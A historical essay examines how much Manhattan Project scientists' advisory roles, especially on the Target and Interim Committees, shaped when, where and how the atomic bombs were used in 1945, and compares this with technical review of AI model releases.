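# Whether scientists' formal advisory role can shape how a weapons capability is deployed

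## Who decided, who advised and what counts as influence

A formal advisory role is a recognised position, such as a committee seat or a review function, from which a person advises on a decision that someone else makes. Several physicists held such roles in the Manhattan Project, the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. Staff at AI companies hold them now when they judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. In both settings the decision concerns deployment, which means putting a capability to use, whether by dropping a bomb on a target in 1945 or by releasing an AI model or allowing a particular use of it today.

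The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August. Some Manhattan Project scientists had objected to such an attack beforehand, and others had recommended it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that many employees learned only from the radio what they had been working on. How much the objectors could have changed depends a good deal on their position relative to the people who decided.

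### The chain of authority in 1945

President Harry Truman made the decision. According to the U.S. Army's official history (1957), he leaned heavily on his senior advisers, but the final choice was "his and his alone". He came to the matter late, after Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. On 25 April, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, went to the White House to explain a project he had refused to tell Truman anything about when Truman was a senator.

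Stimson was next in the chain. As Stimson (1947) explained in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, from May 1943 he answered directly to the president for the whole atomic programme, and he was also the president's senior adviser on the military use of atomic energy. His chief advisers were General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff; Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office; James Conant, the president of Harvard; and General Leslie Groves.

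Groves had run the project day to day since September 1942. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's account of the work by the physicist Henry Smyth, lists Groves's duties as coordinating the sites, finding raw materials, setting production schedules, arranging for the use of the bombs, and maintaining security. An objector therefore faced an officer who was preparing the attack and also controlled what anyone in the project could know or say about it.

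The laboratory directors ranked below Groves. Arthur Compton ran the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago (the Met Lab), where most of the organised objection originated. J. Robert Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos in New Mexico, which developed the bomb, and Ernest Lawrence led the work at Berkeley. Group leaders and staff worked under them. The scientists therefore held very different positions in the hierarchy. Bush and Conant belonged to the small group that made policy, while a chemist in Chicago had a group leader, a director and a general between himself and the Secretary of War, who in turn reported to the president.

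Few people ever spoke to the president about the bomb. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves remembered Bush as the only line of communication with Roosevelt that he knew of. His recollection was slightly too narrow. Stimson's diary records a lunch with Roosevelt in March 1945 at which they discussed the bomb, and Groves himself wrote that April of reports going up through Marshall and Stimson.

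### Secrecy as a limit on objection

In March 1942 Roosevelt sent Bush a short note that authorised the project and required "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read the phrase as a mandate to hide even the existence of a secret project.

The policy was called compartmentalisation, and the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how it worked. A person could have classified information only if the job required it, and only as much as the job required. Managers had to divide employees into small teams where possible, each working on its own phase, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work. Groves called the policy "the very heart of security" and summed it up as letting each man know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else".

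The same approach applied between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They allowed an exchange only if it would benefit the work at both places, named the individuals who could take part, and excluded some categories of information, including military weapons and the time schedules of the various developments. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Under the agreement, Chicago, the laboratory with the most objectors, had no right to know what the weapon would look like or when it would be ready. Some information got through anyway, as Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who became Chicago's best-known objector, said himself. But officials can dismiss an argument based on leaks more easily than one based on the schedule.

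Scientists had more freedom within Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific colloquia. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers elsewhere could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. These restrictions made it hard for dissenters at different sites to find one another, let alone act together.

Scientists had even less opportunity to take their views outside the project. From June 1943 editors and broadcasters kept atomic energy out of the news at the request of the Office of Censorship, and by the later part of the war the project's own security staff were reading some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for disclosures. Congress offered little more opportunity, although seven of its leaders received a briefing in 1944. When Representative Albert Engel threatened in February 1945 to fight the budget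 and make public the rumours he had heard, Stimson and a colleague of Engel's dissuaded him by promising a visit to some of the outlying installations.

Enforcement was thorough but mostly mild. From September 1943, the project's investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leakage and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations, according to the official history summarised by the Federation of American Scientists in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). An employee at fault usually got a reprimand, a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply, and a warning. Most of these cases seem to have been careless talk, and the Army's historians thought that patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front did more for secrecy than the law. An objector who wanted to go outside the chain of command therefore had to break faith with colleagues as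 well as break a regulation.

In his petition cover letter of July 4, 1945, Szilard told colleagues that signing might bring them the displeasure of those in charge, but no risk to life or liberty. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents that Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser the same day, as part of an effort to find grounds for action against Szilard.

### Channels, and the difference between advice, consent and veto

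A channel is any route by which an objection reaches a decision-maker. An objector can speak as a committee member, go through line management, sign a petition, appeal in person to someone powerful, publish a letter, or resign.

In 1945 secrecy ruled out public letters, and scientists' other means of influence worked to varying degrees. Very few scientists had a committee seat, chiefly the four physicists of the Scientific Panel. Everyone else was expected to go through line management, and petitions had to go the same way. Personal appeals depended on fame. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill to argue for openness about the bomb before an arms race began, but he persuaded neither. Scientists could also resign, but only quietly. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month because he found compartmentalisation intolerable, comparing it to working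 with "three hands tied behind your back". The compartmentalisation policy did not change, and by early 1944 most of the staff had come to accept it.

The value of a channel depends on which of three kinds of power its user has. An adviser offers a view that the decision-maker may ignore. A party with a right of consent must agree before the decision-maker can act. A party with a veto can stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead.

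The S-1 Executive Committee, a group of senior scientists who voted on which lines of research to fund, is a good example of advice in the early project. Smyth wrote that its recommendations "were not binding but were usually followed". That record is weak evidence of real power, because Bush alone could commit the money. He had also created the committee in 1942 by abolishing its larger predecessor, so its members had good reason to recommend things he would accept. The committee stopped meeting in 1943, once the Army had taken over the contracts.

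A right of consent also existed, though no scientist held it. Two days before the White House briefing, Groves (1945) summarised the Quebec Agreement of 1943 in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. Under the agreement, Britain and the United States would not use the bomb against a third country "except by mutual consent". Such a right forces the decision-maker to ask first, which a veto may not do. The holder of a veto has to learn of a plan in time to block it, and that was difficult in a compartmentalised project.

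Stimson exercised the clearest veto of 1945 when he struck Kyoto from the target list, as the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* records. Some apparent vetoes are weaker. In February 1942 the Navy refused Arthur Compton a security clearance because he had signed petitions that it thought too radical, but Bush overrode the refusal. If someone higher up can set an objection aside without consequence, the objection is only advice, even if the procedure calls it a veto.

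### The parts of a deployment decision

"The decision to use the bomb" covers at least five questions: whether to use it, when, where, how, and with what warning. A person could have power over one of these and not the others. When Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list, for example, he changed only where a bomb fell.

Whether to use the bomb at all got less attention than when, where and how to use it. Stimson wrote that from 1941 to 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest that atomic energy should not be used in war. The Army's historian reached the same view. In his account, Roosevelt's last talk with Stimson dealt mainly with the effects of using the bomb, and the April briefing of Truman dealt largely with diplomatic and political consequences. Stimson then obtained Truman's approval for a new body, the Interim Committee, to take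 up the remaining questions. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant among other buildings, and without warning of the weapon's nature. Each recommendation concerns when, where or how to use the bomb and presupposes that it would be used.

The difference between whether to use the bomb and how to use it matters for judging objectors, because many of them were also arguing about how. A scientist who wanted a demonstration, an explosion before witnesses and away from any city, accepted that the bomb would go off and disputed where and with what warning. An adviser may also get their way on one part of a decision but not another, which a single verdict of "ignored" or "influential" would miss.

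### Four tests of influence

An adviser has influenced a decision if it would have been different had the adviser said something else, or nothing. No one can test this directly for the decisions of 1945, but the documents usually show whether four of the conditions that give advice a chance of making a difference were met.

Influence depends partly on who framed the question. A panel asked how to use a weapon can answer well without considering whether to use it, and its members may not notice that someone else has already made that decision.

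Influence also depends on when advisers are consulted. Groves's memorandum of 23 April 1945 shows that anyone consulted after that date was arguing against a plan already under way. Before Truman's briefing, Groves expected the first uranium bomb to be ready about 1 August. A special air group had been formed and trained, and its first elements were about to leave for overseas. He wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

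It also matters who passed the scientists' advice on. Compton forwarded the Chicago scientists' papers to Washington and, according to American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001), attached highly opinionated summaries of his own. The CERN Courier likewise describes Compton and Oppenheimer as go-betweens for colleagues whose proposals they opposed. Even an honest go-between could weaken the advice this way, because the reader in Washington received the objection together with a more senior man's reason to discount it.

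The last test is whether the adviser could stop anything, in the sense set out above. Stimson said the Interim Committee's function was "entirely advisory".

Being heard does not by itself meet any of these tests. Bohr was heard at the highest level. At a meeting on 31 May 1945, Stimson urged the physicists present to speak freely on any scientific or political aspect of the subject, and he later described the committee and its panel as a channel for other scientists' views. These accounts, if accurate, show only that opinions reached the people in charge. Some objectors had modest hopes of influence anyway. Szilard thought the chance of changing events might be small, but he still wanted a large number of scientists "clearly and unmistakably on record", which a petition can achieve even if it persuades no one.

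Agreement between an adviser and a decision-maker is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Stimson said that the committee's conclusions were similar to his own, "although I reached mine independently". If so, he would have recommended much the same thing without the committee. His statement should be treated with some caution, since he was writing in 1947 to answer critics and had an interest in showing both that he took the best advice and that he knew his own mind. Even without it, agreement would be hard to interpret. Advisers and officials may agree because the advice was persuasive, because the official picked people who already thought as he did, or because everyone had the same information and the same war to win. The record of agreement looks the same in each case. When Bush reorganised the uranium work in December 1941, he did not formally consult the S-1 Section, the scientists'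 committee it affected. Its members had no part in the decision, although Smyth had no doubt that most of them strongly favoured the change.

Cases where advisers and officials disagree tell us more about influence than cases where they agree, because the outcome has to go against someone. But looking at open disagreements can miss some influence, since officials sometimes drop an option because they expect their experts to resist it, and this leaves little written record.

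### Why AI release review invites the comparison

Some AI companies now test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. Under their own policies, a model that reaches a set level of danger, called a capability threshold, requires stronger safeguards or limits on its release. Technical reviewers (at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group) study the results and make a recommendation, and somebody else decides. This is close to the arrangement of 1945, when people with rare technical knowledge advised on the use of something dangerous that their own organisation had built and wanted to use. The same questions apply about how the choice is framed, when the advice arrives, who carries it to the decision-maker and whether the advisers can stop the decision. As in 1945, the decision also has several parts, because a company settles whether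 to release a model, when, to whom and with which safeguards.

A company differs greatly from a state at war, however. Its executives answer to a board, investors and the law, and their reasons to press ahead are commercial as well as strategic. When the customer is a military, there is also a second decision-maker outside the company.

AI companies also release models repeatedly, whereas the physicists had only one first use to argue about, and the United States dropped a second bomb three days after Hiroshima. A reviewer who loses the argument over one model will usually review another within months and can draw on evidence from the last release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also restrict or withdraw it after release. Reviewers might gain influence through this repetition, or they might learn which objections are not worth raising.

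AI company staff are free to quit and speak publicly, and newspapers are free to print what they say. Confidentiality agreements can limit what they disclose, and classified work would bring back some of the wartime secrecy rules. Szilard did not have this freedom even after the war ended. The Manhattan District wrote to him that Japan's surrender did not "in any way alter" the limits on what he could release.

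## Los Alamos and the Target Committee, 1943–1945

Scientists had their greatest effect on how the United States used the bomb before anyone asked them to recommend a target. In *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, the historian Sean Malloy (2007) argues that the plan to bomb cities grew out of engineering choices at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. He argues that the plan reached the most senior officials in Washington only in the spring of 1945, when they had little time to change it. The people who made those engineering choices held no advisory post on targets at the time, but the weapon they designed suited some targets far better than others.

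### A naval target in 1943

The earliest proposals concerned ships and harbours. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Britain whose calculations helped start the Allied programme, warned that radioactive material carried on the wind would probably kill large numbers of civilians. They thought this might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, and suggested setting it off as a depth charge near a naval base.

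Senior American officials first discussed targets on 5 May 1943, at a meeting of the Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the Manhattan Project. Bush, Conant, General Groves, General Styer and an admiral attended. The general view was that the best target for the first bomb would be a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, a Pacific naval base. Styer suggested Tokyo. Someone pointed out that the bomb should be dropped over water deep enough to make it hard to salvage if it failed to explode. The committee chose Japan over Germany for a similar reason, because it thought the Japanese were less likely to learn anything from the bomb.

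Malloy takes the meeting as evidence that Washington began with a military target in mind. The minutes support him, but he found no sign that moral concern played any part. The only recorded reason for preferring a harbour, given in reply to Styer's suggestion of Tokyo, was that a bomb that failed to explode would be harder to salvage from water. That reason would no longer apply once engineers could trust the bomb to go off.

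At the same meeting the committee agreed that Commander William Parsons, a naval officer, was the best engineer for Los Alamos. Officials in Washington then barely discussed targeting for nearly two years. In June 1943 Bush complained that he could not get Roosevelt to talk about using the bomb against Japan or its fleet. Parsons and his colleagues therefore had no firm instructions about what the bomb was supposed to hit.

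### Designing a bomb for cities

Parsons ran the laboratory's Ordnance Division, which had to turn the physicists' calculations into a weapon an aircraft could deliver. His staff took the naval target seriously at first. Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and John von Neumann calculated what an explosion would do to a fleet. An air burst would do the ships little blast damage, although its radiation would kill within two-thirds of a mile. An underwater burst looked more promising, with shock damage to ships up to two miles away, but in a shallow harbour that distance might shrink to 300 yards. By November 1943 the division was designing five weapons, including versions for both kinds of burst, and was seriously considering a bomb that would fit in the space of a torpedo.

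Oppenheimer thought this was too many. On 27 December 1943 he recommended that the division postpone the underwater bomb, which was harder to design. Parsons resisted. After consulting his group leaders, he told Oppenheimer that they could continue without delaying the other work, and in early January he was still asking Conant for an expert in hydrodynamics. Soon afterwards he gave way. Malloy attributes the change to doubts about how well an underwater explosion would work, the difficulty of delivering the bomb, and the wish to have a usable bomb of any type quickly. Oppenheimer and Parsons apparently settled the matter without consulting senior officials in Washington, although those officials' demand for speed had pushed them towards the easiest design.

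That left a bomb that would burst high in the air. Parsons told Groves in May 1944 that the plan was for an aircraft to release the bomb from about 30,000 feet and for it to explode at the height that would damage the most "dwellings and factories" beyond repair. An air burst spreads its damage over a wide area. It flattens light buildings, of which Japanese cities had many, but does relatively little to bunkers, armoured vehicles or warships.

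Delivery problems also favoured cities as targets. The aircraft had to fly very high to escape the blast, and crews had trouble finding and hitting small targets from that height. Parsons complained to Groves in September 1944 that the Army Air Forces tended to make up for poor accuracy by sending more aircraft on repeated missions. That approach was no help when there were very few bombs and each was extremely expensive. A crew could easily find a city from 30,000 feet, and even a badly aimed bomb would destroy much of it.

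Los Alamos kept the project's leaders informed of this. Groves received regular reports on the design, and Conant heard estimates of the likely damage when he visited in the summer of 1944, but no serious discussion of targets followed in Washington. Malloy suggests that Stimson and Marshall either missed the implications of the design or assumed they could return to the question later. The choice of weapon therefore narrowed the range of targets a year before either man considered them.

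### Doubts inside the laboratory

In May 1944 Norman Ramsey, a physicist at Los Alamos and one of Parsons's deputies, asked Parsons whether the most effective use of the first bomb might be a demonstration in more or less uninhabited territory. By September Parsons was writing to Groves about "tender souls" who were appalled at the destruction the bomb might cause. He also reported proposals from "high and responsible quarters" for a staged test in an American desert with foreign observers present. Malloy could not identify the people Parsons meant.

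Parsons thought that a demonstration would invite "a political and military fizzle". He objected mainly that it would take place over a desert with a few sample structures, and not a thousand feet above Times Square, where the human and material destruction would be obvious. He had observed the effects of an accidental munitions explosion at the Port Chicago naval yard that July, and he predicted that observers of a desert test would be intensely disappointed. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves in October that he agreed completely.

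The doubters' proposal therefore reached Groves through a man who opposed it and mocked the people behind it, and the laboratory's director then endorsed that man's view. Bush and Conant proposed a demonstration directly to Stimson in September 1944, as part of a larger plan for international control of atomic energy, but failed to interest him. By December, the only question Parsons still saw about targets was which Japanese city to attack first.

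### The Target Committee's meetings

The Army Air Forces first joined these discussions in late January 1945, when their officers began meeting Los Alamos staff to plan the operation. In April the meetings led to the Target Committee, a group of scientists and air force officers. According to Atomic Archive's *Planning for Surrender*, Groves headed it with his aide, General Thomas Farrell. The committee gave some Los Alamos scientists a formal advisory role on targets for the first time.

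The committee first met on 27 April and decided to look for "large urban areas of not less than 3 miles in diameter" in the more populated parts of Japan. William Burr's collection of declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), notes that members discussed Hiroshima early on as the largest untouched target not on the priority list of the bomber command attacking Japan. They rated Tokyo low because it was "practically all bombed and burned out" (minutes quoted in Malloy 2009, *Four Days in May*). According to the Nuclear Museum's *Target Committee Recommendations*, sixteen areas were proposed for further study.

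The committee may have briefly considered less destructive options. The radio station WFDD, which interviewed Wellerstein for its report, described an initial list that included a remote military installation and Tokyo Bay, where the bomb would have been set off as a demonstration. The Nuclear Museum lists six options considered in this period, including a demonstration, an attack on a military target, and an attack on a city after a warning. The committee's May recommendations included none of these alternatives.

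The second meeting took place in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May. In its summary for Groves, the Target Committee (1945) listed four officers and eight scientists for the first day. The officers included Farrell and Parsons, and the scientists included Oppenheimer, von Neumann, Ramsey and the British physicist William Penney. Bethe joined them for one item.

Oppenheimer presented an agenda of eleven items. Most concerned how to carry out the mission, such as the height of the explosion, the weather, rehearsals, the safety of the aircraft, and what a crew should do with a bomb it could not drop. The members judged even the height of the explosion by the area of damage it would produce, much as Parsons had done a year earlier. Only three items dealt directly with what to hit: the status of possible targets, the "psychological factors" in choosing between them, and use against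 "military" objectives (the quotation marks around "military" are in the original).

Joyce Stearns, a scientist who represented the air force, had surveyed possible targets. He looked for ones that were important, lay in urban areas more than three miles across, could be damaged effectively by a blast, and were unlikely to be attacked by other bombers before August. He brought a list of five that the air force was willing to reserve for the atomic bomb, and those present recommended the first four. The table gives the committee's ratings and reasons, along with Malloy's account of the targets' later history.

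| Target | Rating | Points noted on 10–11 May | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | Population of 1,000,000; industries moving in; an intellectual centre | Stimson removed it |
| Hiroshima | AA | Army depot and port; hills likely to focus the blast; rivers made it a poor target for fire bombs | Bombed on 6 August |
| Yokohama | A | Untouched industrial area, but with the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Japan | Off the list by 28 May |
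| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of Japan's largest arsenals, with urban industrial buildings around it | First choice on 9 August; smoke hid it |
| Niigata | B | Port of growing importance; machine tools and oil refineries | On the final list, but planners in the Pacific rejected its layout |

The members agreed that psychological factors were very important. They wanted the greatest possible effect on Japan and a first use spectacular enough for the rest of the world to recognise the weapon's importance. They thought Kyoto had an advantage because its people were "more highly intelligent" and so better able to appreciate what had hit them. Malloy calls this reasoning shallow, since the committee apparently never asked how terrorising the people of Kyoto would persuade the Japanese government to surrender. He also argues that technical concerns had already led the members to choose a city as the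 target, so psychology affected only which city they preferred.

In its only sentence on purely military targets, the committee said that any "small and strictly military objective" should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, so that poor aim would not waste the bomb. Parsons had made the same argument about accuracy in 1944, and now a committee supported it. The discussion of radiation was similarly narrow. According to the summary, the basic recommendations of Oppenheimer's memo on the subject concerned how far American aircraft should keep from the explosion and the radioactive cloud. The summary does not mention radiation's effects on people in the target city.

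The committee met for the last time on 28 May, at the Pentagon. The minutes that Malloy quotes name three cities, Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. Atomic Archive also lists Kokura Arsenal, but a note Groves wrote two days later refers to three targets, which supports Malloy. The members left the exact aiming points to the crews' base in the Pacific. They also advised the crews to disregard industrial areas as precise targets, because these were small, scattered and on the outskirts of the cities, and to try to place the first bomb in the "center of selected city".

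### Stimson's removal of Kyoto

Stimson and Marshall did not know about these recommendations when they discussed the bomb on 29 May, and their own views differed. Stimson had told Truman on 16 May that the rule of sparing civilians should apply, as far as possible, to any new weapon. Marshall proposed using the bomb first against a purely military target such as a large naval installation. If that did not produce a complete result, the United States could name several large manufacturing areas and warn the people there to leave. His first target resembled the naval target of 1943, but Los Alamos had stopped designing a bomb for that kind of target more than a year earlier.

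The next morning Stimson summoned Groves and asked for the committee's report. Groves had planned to take it to Marshall and said he would rather not show it to Stimson first. In Groves's later account, Stimson replied, "On this matter I am the kingpin." Stimson then sent for the report and called Marshall in. He had visited Kyoto, Japan's cultural capital, in the 1920s and objected to bombing it. He believed the choice of targets should consider how history would regard the United States after the war.

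Groves informed the air force the same day that the two men "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto". Malloy infers from this wording that they objected to more than Kyoto. He may well be right, since both had just expressed doubts about attacking civilians. But Hiroshima and Niigata were still on the list in July, so any wider objection had little lasting effect on the choice of cities. Marshall still pressed for a more military target. When Groves showed him a revised list on 13 June, he preferred Kokura, probably because of its arsenal.

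Groves kept trying to restore Kyoto to the target list. In July, while Stimson was at the Potsdam conference with Truman, Groves persuaded Stimson's aide George Harrison to ask again. Harrison telegraphed that all of Stimson's local military advisers "definitely favor your pet city" and wanted to be free to make it their first choice (*Department of the Army Files*). Stimson refused, and Truman agreed with him, writing in his diary on 25 July that the United States could not drop the bomb on the old capital or the new one. Nagasaki took Kyoto's place on the final list.

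Stimson's veto held because he had authority over Groves, got the report while there was still time to change the list, and refused again when Groves tried to reverse him. The scientists who had doubts in 1944 had none of these advantages. The veto saved Kyoto and put Nagasaki at risk, but it did not change the assumption that the target would be a city.

### Whether firebombing had already settled the matter

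Many historians give Los Alamos little role in the choice of cities as targets. American bombers attacked Tokyo with incendiaries in March 1945, killing as many as 100,000 people, and then burned other cities. In these historians' view, American leaders had already accepted the mass killing of civilians, and the atomic bomb was a more efficient way to do it. The historian J. Samuel Walker called the atomic attacks "a logical extension" of the reasoning behind conventional terror bombing. If he is right, the scientists supplied technical details for a policy others had already made, and their objections would probably have changed nothing.

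Malloy answers mainly by pointing out that the United States turned to deliberate area bombing only in late 1944 and early 1945, after Oppenheimer and Parsons had shelved the underwater bomb by early 1944 and Parsons had written about destroying "dwellings and factories" in May 1944. Malloy adds that in the summer of 1945 several senior officials still had moral reservations about bombing cities. Marshall's proposal of a naval installation as a target on 29 May 1945 is hard to explain if the firebombing had settled the question for everyone.

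The idea of attacking a Japanese city did not originate at Los Alamos. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official air force history, describes an intelligence study of 15 October 1943 which concluded that Japanese cities would be much more vulnerable to fire than comparable German ones. The study estimated that about 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on target could burn out the industrial areas of Japan's twenty leading cities. Air planners had therefore considered burning those cities two months before Oppenheimer proposed postponing the underwater bomb. Styer had suggested Tokyo as a target even earlier.

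But the study assessed what bombers could do and did not set policy, and Malloy's account contains no evidence that it reached Parsons. The air force took no part in atomic targeting until January 1945. The reasons Parsons gave in 1944 concerned blast, altitude and accuracy, and they would have applied even without the firebombing of Tokyo.

Another difficulty for Malloy's thesis is that the naval target was disappearing. In his later article, Malloy observes that the Japanese navy had virtually ceased to exist after the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. If Los Alamos had finished an underwater bomb, Stimson and Marshall could have considered a harbour or a naval base in 1945, but there would have been no great fleet at Truk to sink. Penney also concluded in February 1945 that the case for using the bomb under water against large warships was weak. Washington therefore probably lost less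 by dropping the design than it would have if the war at sea had gone differently.

The air-burst design also did not require anyone to aim at the middle of a city. At their May meeting, the scientists noted that a well-placed bomb at Kokura could destroy the arsenal's more solid structures directly beneath it as well as weaker buildings farther away. Kokura gave them a large military target that suited the weapon, but they ranked it fourth and then, on Malloy's reading of the minutes, left it out on 28 May.

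The two explanations seem to cover different parts of the decision. The bomb's design made cities the easiest targets to attack effectively, and the committee's advice then favoured the centre of a city over its factories. The firebombing made it easier for senior officials to accept such a plan, as Malloy himself grants. It also influenced the list of cities, because the committee wanted undamaged ones where the effects of blast would be obvious. Stimson shared this concern, and on 6 June he told Truman that he was a little afraid that conventional bombing would leave the new weapon without "a fair background to show its strength".

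### Influence without recorded dissent

The aiming point is good evidence of the committee's own influence, because here its advice conflicted with what Stimson wanted. On 28 May the Target Committee advised ignoring factories and aiming for the city centre. Three days later, Stimson accepted a proposal to aim at a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. The bomber crews followed the committee's advice. Malloy argues that Groves, who knew of both positions, never told Stimson they differed, but Stimson had sent for the committee's report on 30 May and may have read the advice himself.

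The Hiroshima crew chose to aim at a T-shaped bridge in the city centre because it was easy to recognise from the air. The explosion devastated the centre but left the major war plants on the outskirts largely untouched. The planned aiming point at Nagasaki was in a downtown residential district, but cloud covered the city, and the bombardier dropped the bomb through a gap over an industrial valley several miles to the north. That bomb was considerably more powerful than the first, yet Malloy puts the immediate deaths at 35,000, against 80,000 at Hiroshima. These figures are rough, and hills sheltered much of Nagasaki's residential area, but the comparison still suggests that the choice of aiming point within a city could affect tens of thousands of lives.

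Scientists and engineers from the project stayed involved to the end. Penney helped the crews on the Pacific island of Tinian choose their aiming points, and Parsons flew to Hiroshima as the officer in charge of arming the bomb. Their influence came from their technical work as well as their advice. Parsons could argue with Oppenheimer's recommendation to postpone the underwater bomb, but nobody in Washington reviewed the result as a decision about targets.

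The minutes record no objection from the committee's scientists to attacking a city. McGeorge Bundy, who helped write Stimson's 1947 article and later became President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that no one on the committee "ever recommended any other kind of target" (quoted in Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction*, 2015). The members did not leave the choice between a city and a military target to others, as they did with the question of bombing the Emperor's palace in Tokyo. They declined to recommend bombing the palace and agreed that any such action should come from "authorities on military policy".

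The lack of recorded dissent does not prove that everyone agreed. The Target Committee summary of the May meeting mostly lists conclusions, in the form "it was agreed", and seldom records who argued for what. It went only to Groves, Parsons and Oppenheimer, all of whom favoured using the bomb on a city. Ramsey, one of its two signatories, had asked Parsons about a demonstration a year earlier. If he still had doubts, they do not appear in the summary.

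## The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel, 1945

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945, and through it the government formally consulted scientists on using the bomb. It dealt with wider policy than the Target Committee, its chairman reported to the president, and it had its own panel of physicists. If a formal advisory role could have changed the decision, it was most likely to do so here.

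### Membership and terms of reference

The committee first met on 9 May. Stimson chaired it, and his aide George Harrison, president of the New York Life Insurance Company, stood in when Stimson was away. James Byrnes, who held no office at the time but became Secretary of State in July, was Truman's personal representative. Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy, and William Clayton, an Assistant Secretary of State, represented their departments. Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, all leaders of wartime science, were the other three members. Karl Compton was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur Compton's brother. Marshall and Groves attended some meetings but were not members. The four physicists of the Scientific Panel (Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer) were not members either, and advised the committee when it consulted them.

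The committee's written task was narrower than its later reputation suggests. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the committee's official function, which was to study "temporary war controls and later publicity" and to recommend postwar arrangements for research, controls and legislation, with no mention of the military use of the bomb. The Department of Energy says the committee was charged with recommending the proper use of atomic weapons in wartime, but this describes what the members ended up doing better than what Stimson first asked of them. Part of their work was to draft the statements the government would publish right after the first attack, so they began by assuming there would be one.

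Groves later said more bluntly that the committee's advice mattered less than showing Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone, and that the decisions came from people "well removed from the immediate influence of men in uniform". Groves had his own reasons to play down a civilian body, and Stimson's diary suggests that Stimson took the committee's subject very seriously. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History similarly says that the Scientific Panel existed partly to appease growing discontent among the project's scientists. The panel's four physicists had permission to tell their staff that the committee had met and that they had enjoyed "complete freedom to present their views".

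### The meetings of 31 May and 1 June

The Panel's four physicists joined the committee at the Pentagon on the morning of 31 May. Stimson opened the meeting by calling the project "a new relationship of man to the universe" and warned that it might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up". Malloy recounts that the morning's discussion was mostly about the postwar world. Oppenheimer proposed a free exchange of information on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Lawrence wanted the country to build a large stockpile of bombs and material. Marshall suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test, which was due in New Mexico that summer. According to Burr, the group also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists", treating some of the physicists' colleagues as a security matter.

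According to *The Interim Committee Report*, part of an official history of the project, Lawrence suggested over lunch that demonstrating the bomb's power to the Japanese might persuade them to surrender. Marshall, who two days earlier had wanted to bomb a naval base first, had left to attend to other business. The best evidence of how the others replied is a letter Lawrence wrote on 17 August, eleven days after Hiroshima. He remembered Oppenheimer and Groves agreeing that the only way to stage a demonstration was to "attack a real target of built-up structures". In 1944, Parsons had made much the same objection to a desert test.

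The official history lists four reasons for rejecting Lawrence's idea. The bomb might fail to explode, the Japanese might move American prisoners of war into the area, they might shoot down the plane, and the new weapon would lose its power to shock. Stimson later added that the country had no bombs to waste. He also thought that the New Mexico test could not rule out a dud, because engineers would set off that bomb on the ground, leaving the mechanism for exploding one at a chosen height in the air unproven.

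The Japanese could move prisoners to the site or attack the plane only if the Americans announced a time and place in territory that Japan controlled. An explosion on a remote island before invited observers carried neither risk. The stronger objections were the fear of a dud and the shortage of bombs, which applied to any demonstration. According to the U.S. Army, only two bombs would be available by August, and Groves estimated that it would take two to end the war. The claim that a demonstration would lessen the shock was a judgement about how Japan's leaders would react, and nobody present was an expert on Japan.

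The conversation continued into the afternoon session, which began with "much discussion concerning various types of targets and the effects to be produced", according to the minutes. They do not attribute the arguments to anyone. Stimson eventually concluded, with general agreement, that they "could not concentrate on a civilian area", but that the bomb should make a profound psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant, a chemist by training, reconciled the two aims by proposing to aim at a "vital war plant" that had a large workforce and workers' houses close around it. The group also agreed to give no warning.

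Malloy thinks Conant's formula allowed Stimson to believe he was not aiming at civilians, even though the plan required killing large numbers of them. He also thinks Oppenheimer's rejection of a demonstration probably helped Stimson accept the plan. If so, Oppenheimer had some influence on 31 May, and he used it against the demonstration Lawrence had suggested. Had he supported Lawrence, the idea might at least have reached Truman as a proposal with technical backing, though the fear of a dud would have remained.

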